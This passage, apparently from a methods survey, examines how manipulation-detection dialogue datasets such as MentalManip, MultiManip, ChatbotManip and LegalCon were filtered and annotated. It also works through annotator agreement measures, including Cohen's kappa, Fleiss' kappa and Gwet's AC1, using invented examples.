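The 34% measures how often GPT-4 Turbo was right when it flagged a dialogue, not how many manipulative dialogues it missed. Wang and colleagues report no check for missed dialogues. The BERT classifier couldn't recover them because it processed only flagged dialogues, so annotators read them only if the phrase search found them. A language model therefore strongly influenced which dialogues people labeled, although people assigned every final label in MentalManip.

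The published counts suggest that the two searches found mostly different dialogues. Wang and colleagues removed only 269 of the 5,145 hits before annotation, so the searches can have had at most 269 dialogues in common. At least 1,137 of the 1,406 phrase matches were therefore missing from the list that GPT-4 Turbo and BERT produced (our calculation). Many of these may have been harmless, but if annotators judged a good share of them manipulative, the models missed many manipulative dialogues.

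Filtering also shapes the negative examples, because all 1,182 dialogues that the majority labelled non-manipulative had first turned up in one of the searches. They are useful for teaching a detector to distinguish manipulation from mere hostility, but they include little small talk, so the dataset can't be used to measure how often a detector would wrongly flag it.

The filter can also make a detector look better than it is. In a hypothetical example of ours, a collection contains 500 manipulative dialogues and the filter passes 300 of them. A detector that finds 270 of those 300 scores 90% on the dataset. If it finds only 20 of the 200 that the filter missed, its true rate is 58% (290 of 500). Such a gap is most likely when the filter and the detector are similar models, because similar models tend to make similar mistakes.

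Khanna and colleagues relied on a model even more heavily for MultiManip. They cut the *Survivor* transcripts into overlapping chunks of 10,000 characters and gave these to Llama-3.1-70B, along with the name and definition of one technique. The model had to extract three-person conversations in which one participant used that technique on another and everyone spoke more than once. They used a separate prompt to find conversations with no manipulation. Both searches could easily miss borderline conversations, which may partly explain why annotators found the non-manipulative conversations comparatively easy.

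This method also largely determined the mix of techniques. MultiManip has between 9 and 12 dialogues for each of its eleven techniques. MentalManip uses the same list, but its counts are very uneven. *Detecting Mental Manipulation in Speech via Synthetic Multi‑Speaker Dialogue* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports 607 instances of persuasion or seduction among MentalManip's unanimously labelled dialogues and only 30 of playing the servant role. Khanna and colleagues write that MultiManip's balanced distribution mirrors real conversation, but it more likely results from their searching for one technique at a time and then checking by hand for variety.

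The filter used to build one dataset can affect later datasets. To build ReaMent, Gao and colleagues screened 102,323 dialogues with a small model, apparently trained on MentalManip, which they describe as the only dataset for the task. The model selected 9,401 dialogues, and annotators labelled those that passed a quality check. Kinds of manipulation that GPT-4 Turbo missed when filtering film scripts for MentalManip would have been scarce in the small model's training data, and are probably scarce in ReaMent too.

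### Why a generation prompt is not a label

Researchers who generate their conversations don't have to search for rare examples, but they still need annotators, because the prompt doesn't reliably predict whether a conversation will be judged manipulative. In ChatbotManip, annotators judged conversations manipulative 84% of the time when the prompt requested manipulation, 75% when it requested persuasion and 10% when it requested help. If Contro and colleagues had labelled conversations manipulative only when the prompt requested manipulation, those labels would have contradicted about 26% of the annotations. Counting requests for persuasion as manipulative too would still have contradicted about one annotation in six (our calculations, based on the number of annotations in each group).

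The prompts also indicate some tactics more reliably than others. Annotators recognized the requested tactic in 92% of the conversations prompted for gaslighting but in only 61% of those prompted for emotional blackmail. They also found unrequested tactics, such as negging in the gaslighting conversations, which labels copied from the prompts would omit.

Gao and colleagues make a similar assumption when they enlarge their training data. They have a language model combine two dialogues with the same label into a new one, then revise it so that the label still fits. They checked a random sample of the new dialogues by hand, but no person has confirmed the labels on the rest.

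Prompts are still worth recording. The gap between 84% and 10% is good evidence that ChatbotManip's annotators were responding to something in the text.

### What annotators see and hear

Dataset builders usually hide speakers' names to protect privacy or reduce bias. Wang and colleagues replaced them with "Person1" and "Person2" but left names inside the lines, so in one published example Person2 says, "But I'm scared Telly." MultiManip leaves names in the lines too. Hiding names can also remove clues to sex and kinship, which may help a reader judge how much power one person has over another. LegalCon's role labels keep some of that information, but the label "Defendant" may itself make readers suspicious of the speaker, and a single "Judge" label would merge nine Supreme Court justices into one speaker.

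Some of MentalManip's annotators recognized scenes from well-known films such as *The Talented Mr. Ripley*. Someone who knows that Ripley is an impostor will read his compliments differently from someone who has seen only a few lines of dialogue. Asking annotators whether they recognized each scene would have let the researchers measure this effect. Wang and colleagues also softened profanity to spare their annotators and rephrased some dialogues for readability. Both changes are understandable, but annotators may not recognize a threat when its wording is milder.

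The other dialogues in an annotator's queue can also affect how they judge each one. MentalManip's annotators reported that long sessions made them over-sensitive to signs of manipulation, and MultiManip's annotators warned that too few harmless examples could lead them to find manipulation everywhere. An enriched pool makes both problems more likely.

A transcript also lacks the speakers' voices, which is why MultiManip's annotators found it hard to judge when someone was using anger to manipulate. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of voice with SpeechMentalManip, a spoken version of MentalManip. The film corpus has no matching audio, so they generated each line separately, using a pool of six synthetic voices, and joined the lines with pauses of 0.2 seconds. Eight student volunteers then labelled, as text and as audio, 100 dialogues on which MentalManip's original annotators had been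 unanimous. The table shows how many the volunteers labelled manipulative by majority vote.

| Original label | From text | From audio |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative (50 dialogues) | 31 | 28 |
| Not manipulative (50 dialogues) | 9 | 22 |

The new labels matched the originals for 72 dialogues as text but only 56 as audio, when about 50 would have matched by chance. Most of the drop comes from dialogues that the original annotators had considered harmless. Chen and colleagues suggest that the original labels may miss meaning carried by tone, hesitation and emphasis. This explanation would be more convincing if the volunteers had heard the actors instead of synthetic speech without interruptions or overlap. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such speech may not capture the richness of natural speech. The experiment shows that adding a voice can change the label, but it doesn't show which label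 a listener to the real conversation would choose.

It is also unclear whether listeners agreed with each other less than readers did. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.526 for text and 0.422 for audio, but Fleiss' kappa was almost identical, at 0.513 and 0.514. All four figures come from groups of four annotators whom the researchers chose afterwards for relatively high agreement.

The text result is more worrying for anyone who uses MentalManip. Three students had agreed on the label for all of these dialogues, but the majority of a new group reading transcripts disagreed with them on 28. In 19 of those, the new majority found no manipulation where all three students had found it.

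### Measuring what the filter missed

The best safeguard is to label a random sample of the dialogues that the filter rejected. Mohseni and Spanakis (2026) did this in *Legal Guidance in the Wild*, a study of how people ask chatbots for legal help. They used a language model to screen real conversations for legal content, then kept the 1,061 it selected and an equal number drawn at random from those it rejected. A second model labelled all 2,122 and found legal content in 1,367. It must therefore have found legal content in at least 306 (29%) of the 1,061 rejected conversations, by our calculation. The two models may have applied different standards, but a team that kept only the selected conversations would not have noticed the discrepancy. Mohseni and Spanakis also warn that percentages from such a sample don't show how common legal requests are in the full collection.

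An invented example shows how a random sample can provide that estimate for manipulation. A filter flags 5,000 of 100,000 dialogues. Annotators label 1,000 of the flagged dialogues and find 400 manipulative, which suggests 2,000 among all 5,000. They also label 1,000 drawn at random from the other 95,000 and find 20, which suggests 1,900 more. By these estimates, the overall rate is about 3.9%, and the filter missed nearly half of the manipulative dialogues even though only one in 50 of those it rejected was manipulative. Because 20 is a small count, the true number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 1,200 to 2,900 (our calculations).

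Annotators should receive the flagged and random dialogues mixed, without knowing which is which, so that they apply the same standard to both. Researchers could still do this for MentalManip because the film corpus is public.

Builders should also record how each dialogue entered the dataset, including its source and the search or prompt that produced it. With that record, a user of LegalCon could check whether a detector had learned to recognize manipulation or only television dialogue. LegalCon is also better than film scripts for testing the role of voice, because Oyez publishes recordings of Supreme Court arguments and annotators could judge some of the dialogues from the speakers' real voices.

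## Choosing and training a small team of annotators

Very small teams label manipulation datasets, from four people in LegalCon to 17 in MentalManip. In a team that small, one person with an unusual idea of manipulation can change a noticeable share of the labels.

### What an expert is expert in

An "expert" annotator may be someone who has studied psychology, someone who knows the setting of the conversations, or someone who knows the codebook. Sheshanarayana and colleagues, who created LegalCon, were experts in the third sense because they wrote the codebook, but they mention no legal or psychological training. The psychology professors they consulted checked the list of techniques, not the labels. The professors' approval is a reason to think that guilt-tripping is a sensible category, but it isn't evidence that a particular plaintiff was guilt-tripping anyone.

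Authors are attractive annotators because they cost nothing extra, have a reason to read long transcripts carefully, and can fix an unclear definition as soon as they notice it. But they have also discussed the subject for months, so they share assumptions that aren't in the codebook, and they know which result would suit their paper. LegalCon used its own authors, who were building a detection system based on the idea that courtroom manipulation is subtle and rooted in intent. Someone who expects hidden manipulation may find it in an ordinary cross-examination. There is no evidence that this happened, but outside annotators would have reduced the doubt.

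Hiding a dialogue's source from annotators is only a partial remedy. *SafeTalkCoach* (Tabarsi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes conversations between parents and teenagers about sexual health. Two of its authors checked 20 dialogues from their own system and 20 from each of five rivals for six common mistakes, such as giving too much information, after removing the systems' names and shuffling the dialogues. Their own system had the lowest mistake rate, at 10% against 23% to 40% for the others. But parents in one rival's dialogues spoke about 140 words at a time, compared with 47 in theirs, so the annotators could probably guess the source of many dialogues. LegalCon's annotators could have told a Supreme Court hearing from *Paternity Court* even more easily.

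Students have less at stake in the result. Wang et al. and Khanna et al. preferred applicants with a background in psychology or linguistics, and trained them before they began. Both describe their teams as diverse, but a small team can't show whether background affects the labels. MentalManip had 14 female annotators and three male ones. Pairs of men agreed on 91% of the dialogues they shared and pairs of women on 82%, but three men form only three pairs, so one man whose labels matched the other two's unusually often could account for the gap.

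A screening test can make a team more uniform than its organisers intend. Contro and colleagues wanted the general public's view, but they required a perfect score on a survey that included a difficult English comprehension task and a sample conversation to label. Applicants presumably had to label the conversation as the researchers would have. All seven applicants who passed had a degree, including two with doctorates, and six were aged 25 to 34.

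In *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) chose annotators for ReaMent, a dataset drawn from web videos, by testing their agreement with earlier labels. Applicants labelled 100 dialogues on which MentalManip's annotators had been unanimous, and the team kept 12 students who matched at least 85% of the labels. This test excludes careless readers, but also careful ones who disagree with the earlier team. When volunteers relabelled 100 such dialogues from text for SpeechMentalManip, their majority label matched only 72, which would have failed the test. Good agreement among ReaMent's annotators would therefore partly reflect how Gao and colleagues chose them.

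### Whether experts label differently

No manipulation dataset discussed here includes a clean comparison of expert and lay labels. Wang and colleagues may have been able to make one, because the students probably labelled some of the same film dialogues that the researchers had labelled while building their filter. The comparison would have shown whether the students applied a looser standard.

For IMPACTeen, Szczęsny and colleagues recruited five people from each of five groups, including teenagers, teachers and psychologists, and had one person from each group label each text. This design can show whether psychologists as a group find more influence than teenagers do, but not whether two psychologists agree with each other more than a psychologist agrees with a teacher, because no two people from the same group labelled the same text. With only five people in each group, one or two individuals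 may also account for a difference between groups.

Professional knowledge doesn't guarantee agreement on short pieces of text. In *You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses*, Na, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied psychological defences, the strategies people use to protect themselves from distress. They asked a professor of psychiatry and a doctoral student to rate the clinical plausibility of 45 automatic analyses of messages from people seeking emotional support. On a seven-point scale, the two differed by 2.22 points on average and came within one point of each other 38% of the time. Two people picking numbers at random would do about as well, differing by 2.29 points on average and coming within one point 39% of the time (our calculation). The reviewers were judging a machine's reasoning, though, which may be harder to rate than a conversation.

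*FigSIM* (Chen, Carrotte and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of 1,049 internet memes about suicide. For each meme in the main phase, it paired an annotator from psychology with one from computing, because a psychologist or suicide prevention specialist may recognise a risk that a computing researcher misses, while the computing researcher may be more familiar with memes. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.65 for the severity of the suicidal content and averaged 0.56 for figurative language, such as irony. This shows that people from two disciplines can apply one codebook fairly consistently after training together. A similar pairing would suit LegalCon, with a lawyer who knows what is normal in court and a psychologist who knows how people put pressure on each other.

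### Training as a series of fresh trials

The teams with the best-documented training followed much the same procedure:

1. Each annotator labels the same small batch alone, using a draft of the codebook.
2. The annotators meet, go through their disagreements and point to the words that led each of them to a label.
3. They decide whether each disagreement came from a slip, an unclear rule or a real difference of opinion, and rewrite the unclear rules.
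4. Everyone labels a new batch alone, using the revised codebook.
5. The team repeats the cycle until agreement on new batches stops rising or reaches a target set in advance.

The new batch matters because relabelling the old one would mainly test whether people remember the meeting.

Na and colleagues published a kappa for every round of training. Their dataset, PsyDefConv, contains 200 emotional support conversations. Two authors, both with expertise in psychology and language processing, gave each message from the person seeking help one of nine labels. Seven were levels of defence, ranging from acting on impulse to mature strategies such as humour. The other two were "no defence" and "needs more information".

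| Stage | Dialogues | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Training round 1 | 10 | 0.496 |
| Training round 2 | 10 | 0.426 |
| Training round 3 | 10 | 0.642 |
| Training round 4 | 10 | 0.667 |
| Formal annotation | 200 | 0.639 |

Agreement dropped in round 2, after a simpler procedure for evaluating messages was introduced. But each round had about 115 messages, so every agreement figure from training has a margin of error of at least ±0.11 by our calculation. The drop in round 2 and the small gain in round 4 could both be chance, but the rise between rounds 2 and 3 is probably real. Agreement then held up over 2,336 messages in the formal annotation, although both annotators could see a model's suggestions by then, which may have helped them agree.

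Tabarsi and colleagues reported a larger gain in agreement from less material. Their two annotators independently checked 12 dialogues for the six mistakes and reached a kappa of 0.28. They discussed their disagreements, wrote definitions and guidelines for each mistake, and reached 0.70 on 12 new dialogues. If each kappa pools all 72 yes-or-no judgements, the second could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9 (our calculation). The guidelines very likely helped, but 12 dialogues are too few to show by how much. The annotators then divided the remaining 96 dialogues between them, so nobody could check whether agreement lasted.

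Codebooks usually gain examples as they are revised, and those examples should match the definitions. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of persuasion, deception and coercion between AI agents, gave people and an automatic scorer both definitions and examples. For three persuasion techniques, the examples were somewhat broader than the definitions. People tended to follow the definitions, and the scorer the examples. People rejected about a third of the scorer's findings for those three techniques, compared with about a fifth for the other five.

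### What a rising kappa shows

Training can raise agreement without improving anyone's understanding of manipulation. Suppose a lawyer asks a mother who left her child with a neighbour, "So you left a six-year-old alone and went to a party?" One annotator marks the question as "framing the narrative" and the other sees normal cross-examination. At their meeting, they agree to mark every question that contains an accusation the witness hasn't admitted. Kappa rises because they now agree about such questions, but they also mark questions whose accusations are true and fair.

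The two annotators have learned a convention. That is useful, because a codebook is largely a collection of conventions, and a dataset that applies them consistently is easier to interpret. It becomes a problem when only the people who attended the meetings know part of the convention. The simplest test is to give the written codebook to someone who wasn't there. If the newcomer agrees with the original annotators about as well as they agree with each other, the codebook contains what they learned. Na and colleagues brought in a new annotator with the same handbook, but they did so to measure how much time the model's suggestions saved.

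If a new annotator applies the convention successfully, that shows only that it can be taught. If most readers who haven't seen the codebook think the lawyer's fair accusations are legitimate, the rule needs changing, no matter how high kappa has risen.

The final agreement figure should exclude pilot dialogues, because the annotators have already discussed them. For example, two annotators might label 100 dialogues, including 40 from the pilot. They agree on all 40 pilot dialogues after discussing them, and on 45 of the 60 new ones, or 75%. Combining the two sets gives 85%, which overstates how well the annotators agree when they work alone. Their original pilot labels should also be excluded, because they were made with an unfinished codebook.

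Chen and colleagues avoided both problems in FigSIM. They used two pilot batches of 50 memes and a third batch of 50 to check agreement before the main phase, then calculated their final figures from the other 900. By contrast, if PsyDefConv's 200 dialogues included the 40 used for training, its annotators had already discussed about a fifth of the messages (our calculation). Tabarsi and colleagues report a kappa of 0.88 from another part of their project, in which two authors judged whether 58 online posts were suitable source material. The two calculated it after discussing the posts and revising their labels, so it measures how far discussion settled their differences.

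### Who labels what

The table shows how seven teams divided the work. An "item" is a dialogue, except in PsyDefConv, where it is a message, and in FigSIM, where it is a meme.

| Dataset | Annotators | People per item | Where the team measured agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LegalCon | 4 authors | not stated | 100 items, afterwards |
| MentalManip | 17 students | 3, in changing combinations | across the dataset |
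| MultiManip | 5 students | 5 | across the dataset |
| ChatbotManip | 7 screened participants | 1 for most, 3 for 100 | 100 items |
| ReaMent | 12 screened students | 3, in fixed groups | across the dataset |
| PsyDefConv | 2 authors | 2 | across the dataset |
| FigSIM | 4 researchers | 2 in the main phase | 900 items, batch by batch |

Having more annotators label each dialogue can correct individual mistakes, and an odd number prevents ties on yes-or-no questions. Suppose each annotator misapplies the codebook to 15% of dialogues. If their mistakes are unrelated, a majority of three will be wrong about 6% of the time and a majority of five about 3% (our calculation). But if they all share a misunderstanding, five are no better than one. The risk of shared misunderstandings is the main statistical argument for including people from outside the author team.

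Full overlap, where everyone labels everything, takes a lot of time when dialogues are long. LegalCon contains roughly a million words. At 240 words a minute, one person would need about 74 hours just to read it once, and four people would need nearly 300 hours in total (our calculation). MultiManip's five students could each label the whole dataset because it has only 220 dialogues.

The cheaper choice is to have several people label each dialogue in a subset and one person label each of the rest. In ChatbotManip, three annotators read each of 100 conversations, which leaves about 450 of the 553 with a single annotator. (The exact number is uncertain, because this design needs at least 753 reviews and Contro and colleagues report 719.) *Inter-Agent Influence* used two annotators for 53 of 300 items (our calculation from its 353 ratings). The team can use the subset to estimate how often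 annotators disagree, but not to correct individual mistakes in the rest of the dataset. The subset is a fair sample only if the team draws it at random, spreads it over the whole project and doesn't tell annotators which dialogues it includes. People who know that someone will check their work may take more care.

With three people per dialogue, a team must also decide whether to keep the same people together. Wang and colleagues avoided repeatedly giving the same pairs of annotators the same dialogues. Seventeen people form 136 pairs, so with more than 13,000 annotations, each pair would share roughly 100 dialogues if the work were spread evenly (our calculation). That is enough overlap to identify someone who disagrees with nearly everybody. In MentalManip, every annotator's average agreement with their partners was at least 70%.

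Gao and colleagues used four fixed groups of three annotators and gave each group different dialogues, so each annotator could be compared with only two others. If one group labels 60% of its dialogues manipulative and another labels 40%, the first may have a looser standard or more manipulative dialogues. Giving all four groups the same 100 dialogues, mixed into their other work, would help distinguish between these explanations.

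The timing of agreement checks also affects what a team can do about a poor result. Chen and colleagues checked agreement after every batch of memes, so they could correct problems while annotation was still under way. LegalCon measured agreement after labelling the dataset. When the alpha for techniques came out at 0.41, the only options were to accept it or revise finished work.

Annotators who keep discussing disagreements during the work may start to anticipate each other's answers. They should submit their labels before any discussion, and the team should keep those original labels even if it later changes the final ones. Otherwise nobody can tell how much of the agreement came from the codebook and how much from discussion.

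### Fatigue, confidence and feedback

MentalManip's annotators each had to read at least 765 dialogues on average (our calculation), which helps explain the long sessions that made them over-sensitive. Khanna and colleagues recommended no more than 20 dialogues a day for MultiManip, so 220 dialogues would take at least 11 days. At that rate, one person would need 54 days (our calculation) to annotate LegalCon, whose dialogues are also much longer than a film scene.

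If everyone reads the dialogues in the same order, all the annotators may become over-sensitive to manipulation at the same point, and majority voting won't remove the resulting errors. Giving each person a different random order makes that less likely. It also makes over-sensitivity easier to detect. If someone marks 60 of their first 100 dialogues manipulative and 80 of their last 100, the dialogues are unlikely to explain the difference.

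Szczęsny and colleagues built a more direct check into IMPACTeen. Each annotator labelled 30 texts, then 174 or 175 others, and then the first 30 again without access to their earlier answers. Because the texts are the same, any change must come from the annotator, though it could reflect growing skill as well as tiredness. Thirty texts are enough to detect only large changes, since someone who has changed their mind about one text in ten will change only about three answers.

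Annotators' confidence is a poor guide to who is reliable. In MentalManip, the rank correlation between annotators' average confidence and their agreement with the others was -0.21 (p = 0.41). More confident annotators agreed slightly less, but a correlation this weak could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues, who found this surprising, suggest that some people habitually give high ratings and others low ones, and that people differ in how much evidence they need before calling something manipulative.

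Confidence ratings may still be useful despite this result. With 17 people, only a correlation of nearly 0.5 in either direction would have been distinguishable from chance (our calculation). The comparison also doesn't address the more practical question of whether an annotator's own low ratings fall on the dialogues that other people dispute. A cautious annotator may never give a five but still know which dialogues are difficult.

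Annotators' impressions of difficulty can also be misleading. MultiManip's annotators reported that feigning innocence was one of the easier techniques to identify and that intimidation was hard. Yet feigning innocence had the lowest average agreement score of the eleven techniques, at 1.78, while intimidation scored 2.30. Khanna and colleagues also list feigning innocence among the difficult techniques elsewhere in the paper. Each score comes from only about ten dialogues, so the ranking is rough, but annotators may all find a technique easy to identify while each understanding it differently.

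Feedback is more useful when it describes a specific kind of case, such as the scenes of mutual manipulation in MentalManip. Those scenes need a codebook rule, such as letting annotators name two manipulators and record each one's techniques separately, because more rest or confidence wouldn't make them easier to label. If a team adds such a rule halfway through, it also has to revisit the affected dialogues it has already labelled, or the dataset will mix labels from two different codebooks.

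## Measuring agreement on yes-or-no and single-choice questions

Raw agreement is the share of dialogues on which two annotators gave the same label, including matches that happen by chance. Chance agreement is higher when there are fewer possible labels. Two people who answer yes-or-no questions by tossing coins would agree on about half of them, but if they picked at random among LegalCon's five courtroom roles, they would agree on about a fifth. Chance agreement is also higher when one label is very common. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give these two reasons why raw agreement can't be compared between studies without a correction for chance.

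### Cohen's kappa

The best-known correction comes from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who proposed it in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales* (1960):

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The numerator of kappa is the annotators' agreement beyond what chance predicts, and the denominator is the most agreement beyond chance they could have reached. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

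In an invented example, Asha and Ben each decide whether the same 100 dialogues are manipulative.

| | Ben: yes | Ben: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha: yes | 55 | 8 | 63 |
| Asha: no | 7 | 30 | 37 |
| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

Asha and Ben agree on 85 of the 100 dialogues, so observed agreement is 0.85. Asha says yes to 63% and Ben to 62%. If their answers were unrelated, both would say yes to 0.63 × 0.62, or 39.1%, and both would say no to 0.37 × 0.38, or 14.1%. Expected agreement is the sum of these, 0.531. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.531) / (1 − 0.531), or 0.68 (our calculation). We chose the numbers to give the same kappa as LegalCon's yes-or-no question, with a similar share of yes answers.

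The method also works for single-choice questions with more than two answers, such as who the primary manipulator is. Expected agreement is then the sum of one product for each possible answer. Ordinary kappa counts every disagreement equally, so choosing the plaintiff's lawyer instead of the plaintiff counts the same as choosing the judge. Cohen's later weighted version allows partial credit for near misses, but someone has to decide how much credit to give each one.

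### What a check on 100 dialogues can show

With a different 100 dialogues, Asha and Ben would have obtained a somewhat different kappa. The standard error, which measures this variation, is approximately √(observed × (1 − observed) / number of dialogues) / (1 − expected). Here it is 0.076. Kappa plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.53 to 0.83 (our calculation).

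A check on 100 dialogues can therefore show that two annotators agree more often than they would by chance. Artstein and Poesio quote Cohen's view that this is "trivial", since anyone measuring reliability expects much more. The check can't distinguish fairly weak agreement from strong agreement. It also isn't much use for testing a revised codebook, because the results of two separate checks of this size would have to differ by about 0.21 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Narrowing the interval to ±0.10 would take about 220 dialogues, and ±0.05 would take about 890, which is most of LegalCon (our calculations).

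*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures in language research, recommends publishing an interval with every coefficient. LegalCon reports none. Such an interval usually accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of dialogues, so it doesn't show how much the coefficient would change with different annotators. It's also too narrow if many of the dialogues come from the same few hearings, since those dialogues resemble each other.

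### When almost every answer is yes

Now suppose Asha and Ben label another 100 dialogues and both judge nearly all of them manipulative, but they disagree exactly as often as before.

| | Mixed set | Mostly-yes set |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 55 | 82 |
| Both say no | 30 | 3 |
| Only Asha says yes | 8 | 8 |
| Only Ben says yes | 7 | 7 |
| Raw agreement | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Expected agreement | 0.531 | 0.812 |
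| Cohen's kappa | 0.68 | 0.20 |

Raw agreement is still 85%, but kappa has fallen from 0.68 to 0.20 (our calculation). Two people who each say yes to about 90% of dialogues would agree on 81% without reading any of them, so 85% agreement is only slightly better than chance. Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990), in *High agreement but low Kappa*, called this combination a paradox, and many researchers have since treated it as a defect in kappa.

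Artstein and Poesio disagree, arguing that labels are reliable if annotators can tell the categories apart. When one category is very common, annotators can agree often without being able to tell them apart, so the useful test is whether they agree on the rare category. In the mostly-yes set, Asha labels ten dialogues non-manipulative, and Ben agrees about only three of them. In the mixed set, he agrees about 30 of the 37 she labels non-manipulative. Artstein and Poesio show that when one answer is rare, kappa is close to the level of agreement on that answer.

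Their defence seems right, but a low kappa on a lopsided set is still weak evidence that the annotators are bad. Only 18 of the dialogues in the mostly-yes set received a "no" from anyone, and the 95% interval for kappa runs from about −0.07 to 0.47 (our calculation, using a fuller formula for the standard error). Asha and Ben may be able to recognize harmless dialogue but have seen too little of it to show this. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised Krippendorff's alpha, recommends a sample large enough for at least five agreements by chance in each category. At Asha and Ben's rates, the mostly-yes set would need about 450 dialogues to meet this requirement, while the mixed set already meets it with 100 (our calculation).

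In the extreme case, one annotator gives the same answer every time. This happened in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media, where pairs of annotators checked a model's output and judged most of it correct. Kappa was exactly zero on some of the samples. If Asha says yes to everything, she agrees with Ben whenever he says yes. Chance predicts the same rate of agreement, so the top line of the formula is zero however carefully Ben reads. The paper also reports raw agreement and Gwet's AC1, and concludes from those two that agreement was strong. But an annotator who never uses one of the labels has not shown that they can recognize when it applies.

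### The case for and against Gwet's AC1

The statistician Kilem Gwet designed AC1 for lopsided data. It uses the same formula as kappa but calculates expected agreement differently. Kappa's expected agreement is the agreement two annotators would reach if all their answers were unrelated. In *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, Gwet (2008) instead assumes that annotators know the right answer to some items and guess at random on the rest. They can then agree by luck only on items where at least one of them is guessing.

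Nobody can observe how often annotators guess, so Gwet estimates it from their answers, treating a more even split as a sign of more guessing. For a yes-or-no question, if *p* is the average share of yes answers, expected agreement is 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*). In the mixed set, this is 0.469 and AC1 is 0.72. In the mostly-yes set, expected agreement falls to 0.188 and AC1 rises to 0.82 (our calculation). Kappa, by contrast, is much lower for the mostly-yes set than for the mixed set.

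Gwet supports AC1 partly with an example in which two raters look for a trait in 125 people. Both find it in 118, and they disagree about the other seven. Raw agreement is 0.94, but a close relative of kappa is −0.03, which Gwet considers absurd for raters who almost always agree. AC1 for the same ratings is 0.94 (our calculation). AC1 may also vary less from sample to sample. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) cites simulations in which it was often steadier than several versions of kappa for yes-or-no questions.

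In *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, Vach and Gerke (2023) object that 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*) is the rate at which two unrelated raters would *disagree*. AC1 can therefore be high even if two people's answers have no connection. If two annotators each say yes to 90% of dialogues at random, kappa is about 0 and AC1 is about 0.78 (our calculation). Vach and Gerke give a more extreme case, in which each rater says no to ten items in 100 but never to the same one. This is the lowest agreement possible with those totals, yet AC1 is 0.76, while kappa is −0.11.

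Gwet also offers a proof that AC1 is less biased than kappa when one answer is very common. Vach and Gerke reply that the proof takes its "true" agreement from the same model of guessing that produced AC1, so AC1 should be expected to come closest to it. Gwet's data on 125 people can be used to argue for either measure, because the two raters never agreed that someone lacked the trait.

For manipulation datasets, the objections to AC1 are stronger than the case for it. If two tired annotators start saying yes out of habit, AC1 is likely to rise. A detector also has to learn to distinguish manipulative dialogue from harmless dialogue, so the labels need to reflect that difference. If readers only want to know how often two people gave the same answer, raw agreement measures that directly.

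Contro and colleagues preferred AC1 for ChatbotManip because most of its conversations came from prompts that requested manipulation. On the general question of whether the chatbot was manipulative, AC1 was 0.80 and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61, a gap that an excess of yes answers could produce. But for gaslighting, alpha was higher than AC1 (0.38 versus 0.24), which is impossible if both come from the same yes-or-no answers. On such answers, AC1's expected agreement is at most 0.5 and alpha's is at least 0.5, apart from a tiny correction for sample size, and higher expected agreement lowers the score. At least one of the gaslighting figures was therefore probably based on the annotators' original seven-point ratings. Contro and colleagues don't report raw agreement, so readers can't tell how much of the gap on the general question comes from an excess of yes answers.

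Menzner and Leidner advise choosing the main coefficient before seeing the results, then publishing it with raw agreement, the share of each label and at least one alternative coefficient. For two annotators and a yes-or-no question, publishing the counts of the four possible answer pairs (yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes and no-no) would be enough, because readers can use them to calculate whichever coefficient they prefer.

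### Three or more annotators

In 1971, Joseph Fleiss extended chance correction to any fixed number of annotators per item. Observed agreement on a dialogue is the share of annotator pairs who gave the same answer. Three annotators form three pairs, so agreement is 1 if all three agree and 1/3 if they split two to one. Expected agreement is calculated by combining everyone's answers, squaring each answer's share of the total, and adding the squares.

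Wang and colleagues reported a Fleiss' kappa of 0.596 for agreement on whether MentalManip's dialogues were manipulative. They also published how many dialogues had unanimous labels and how many had majority labels, which is enough to recalculate the kappa.

| Three students' answers | Dialogues | Pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|
| All yes | 2,016 | 3 of 3 |
| Two yes, one no | 802 | 1 of 3 |
| One yes, two no | 283 | 1 of 3 |
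| All no | 899 | 3 of 3 |

Agreement is 1 for each of the 2,915 unanimous dialogues and 1/3 for each of the 1,085 split ones, so the mean is 0.819. Of the 12,000 answers, 7,935 (66.1%) are yes, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.661² + 0.339², or 0.552. By our calculation, kappa is (0.819 − 0.552) / (1 − 0.552), or 0.596, which matches the published value.

The match shows that the published kappa covers the 4,000 dialogues in the finished dataset, not the 4,876 that annotators received. If the quality review removed disputed dialogues more often than others, the students agreed less on the full set. The counts are also easier to interpret than kappa. They show that the three students disagreed on 27% of the dialogues that passed the review.

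With so many dialogues, the 95% interval is narrow, at about 0.58 to 0.62 (our calculation). Gwet shows in *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa* that the usual standard error formula, which packages such as SPSS have used, is invalid for confidence intervals, so a standard error copied from software may give a wrong interval. Bootstrapping is safer. A program draws many random samples of dialogues from the dataset, with repeats allowed, and recalculates kappa for each.

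Cohen's kappa calculates expected agreement from each annotator's own share of yes answers, whereas Fleiss' kappa uses everyone's combined share, so despite its name it isn't a direct extension of Cohen's. The difference matters when one person is much stricter than another. Suppose Asha says yes to 80 dialogues in 100 and Ben to only 50, and they agree on 66. Cohen's kappa is 0.32, but Fleiss' method gives 0.25. If both had said yes to 65 and still agreed on 66, both methods would give 0.25 (our calculation). For the same observed agreement, Cohen's kappa is therefore higher when the two differ in strictness, which is another of the paradoxes Feinstein and Cicchetti described.

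Artstein and Poesio recommend combining the shares to judge how reliable a labelling procedure is. This suits a dataset in which most dialogues have only one annotator, because whether a dialogue counts as manipulative may depend on whether Asha or Ben labels it.

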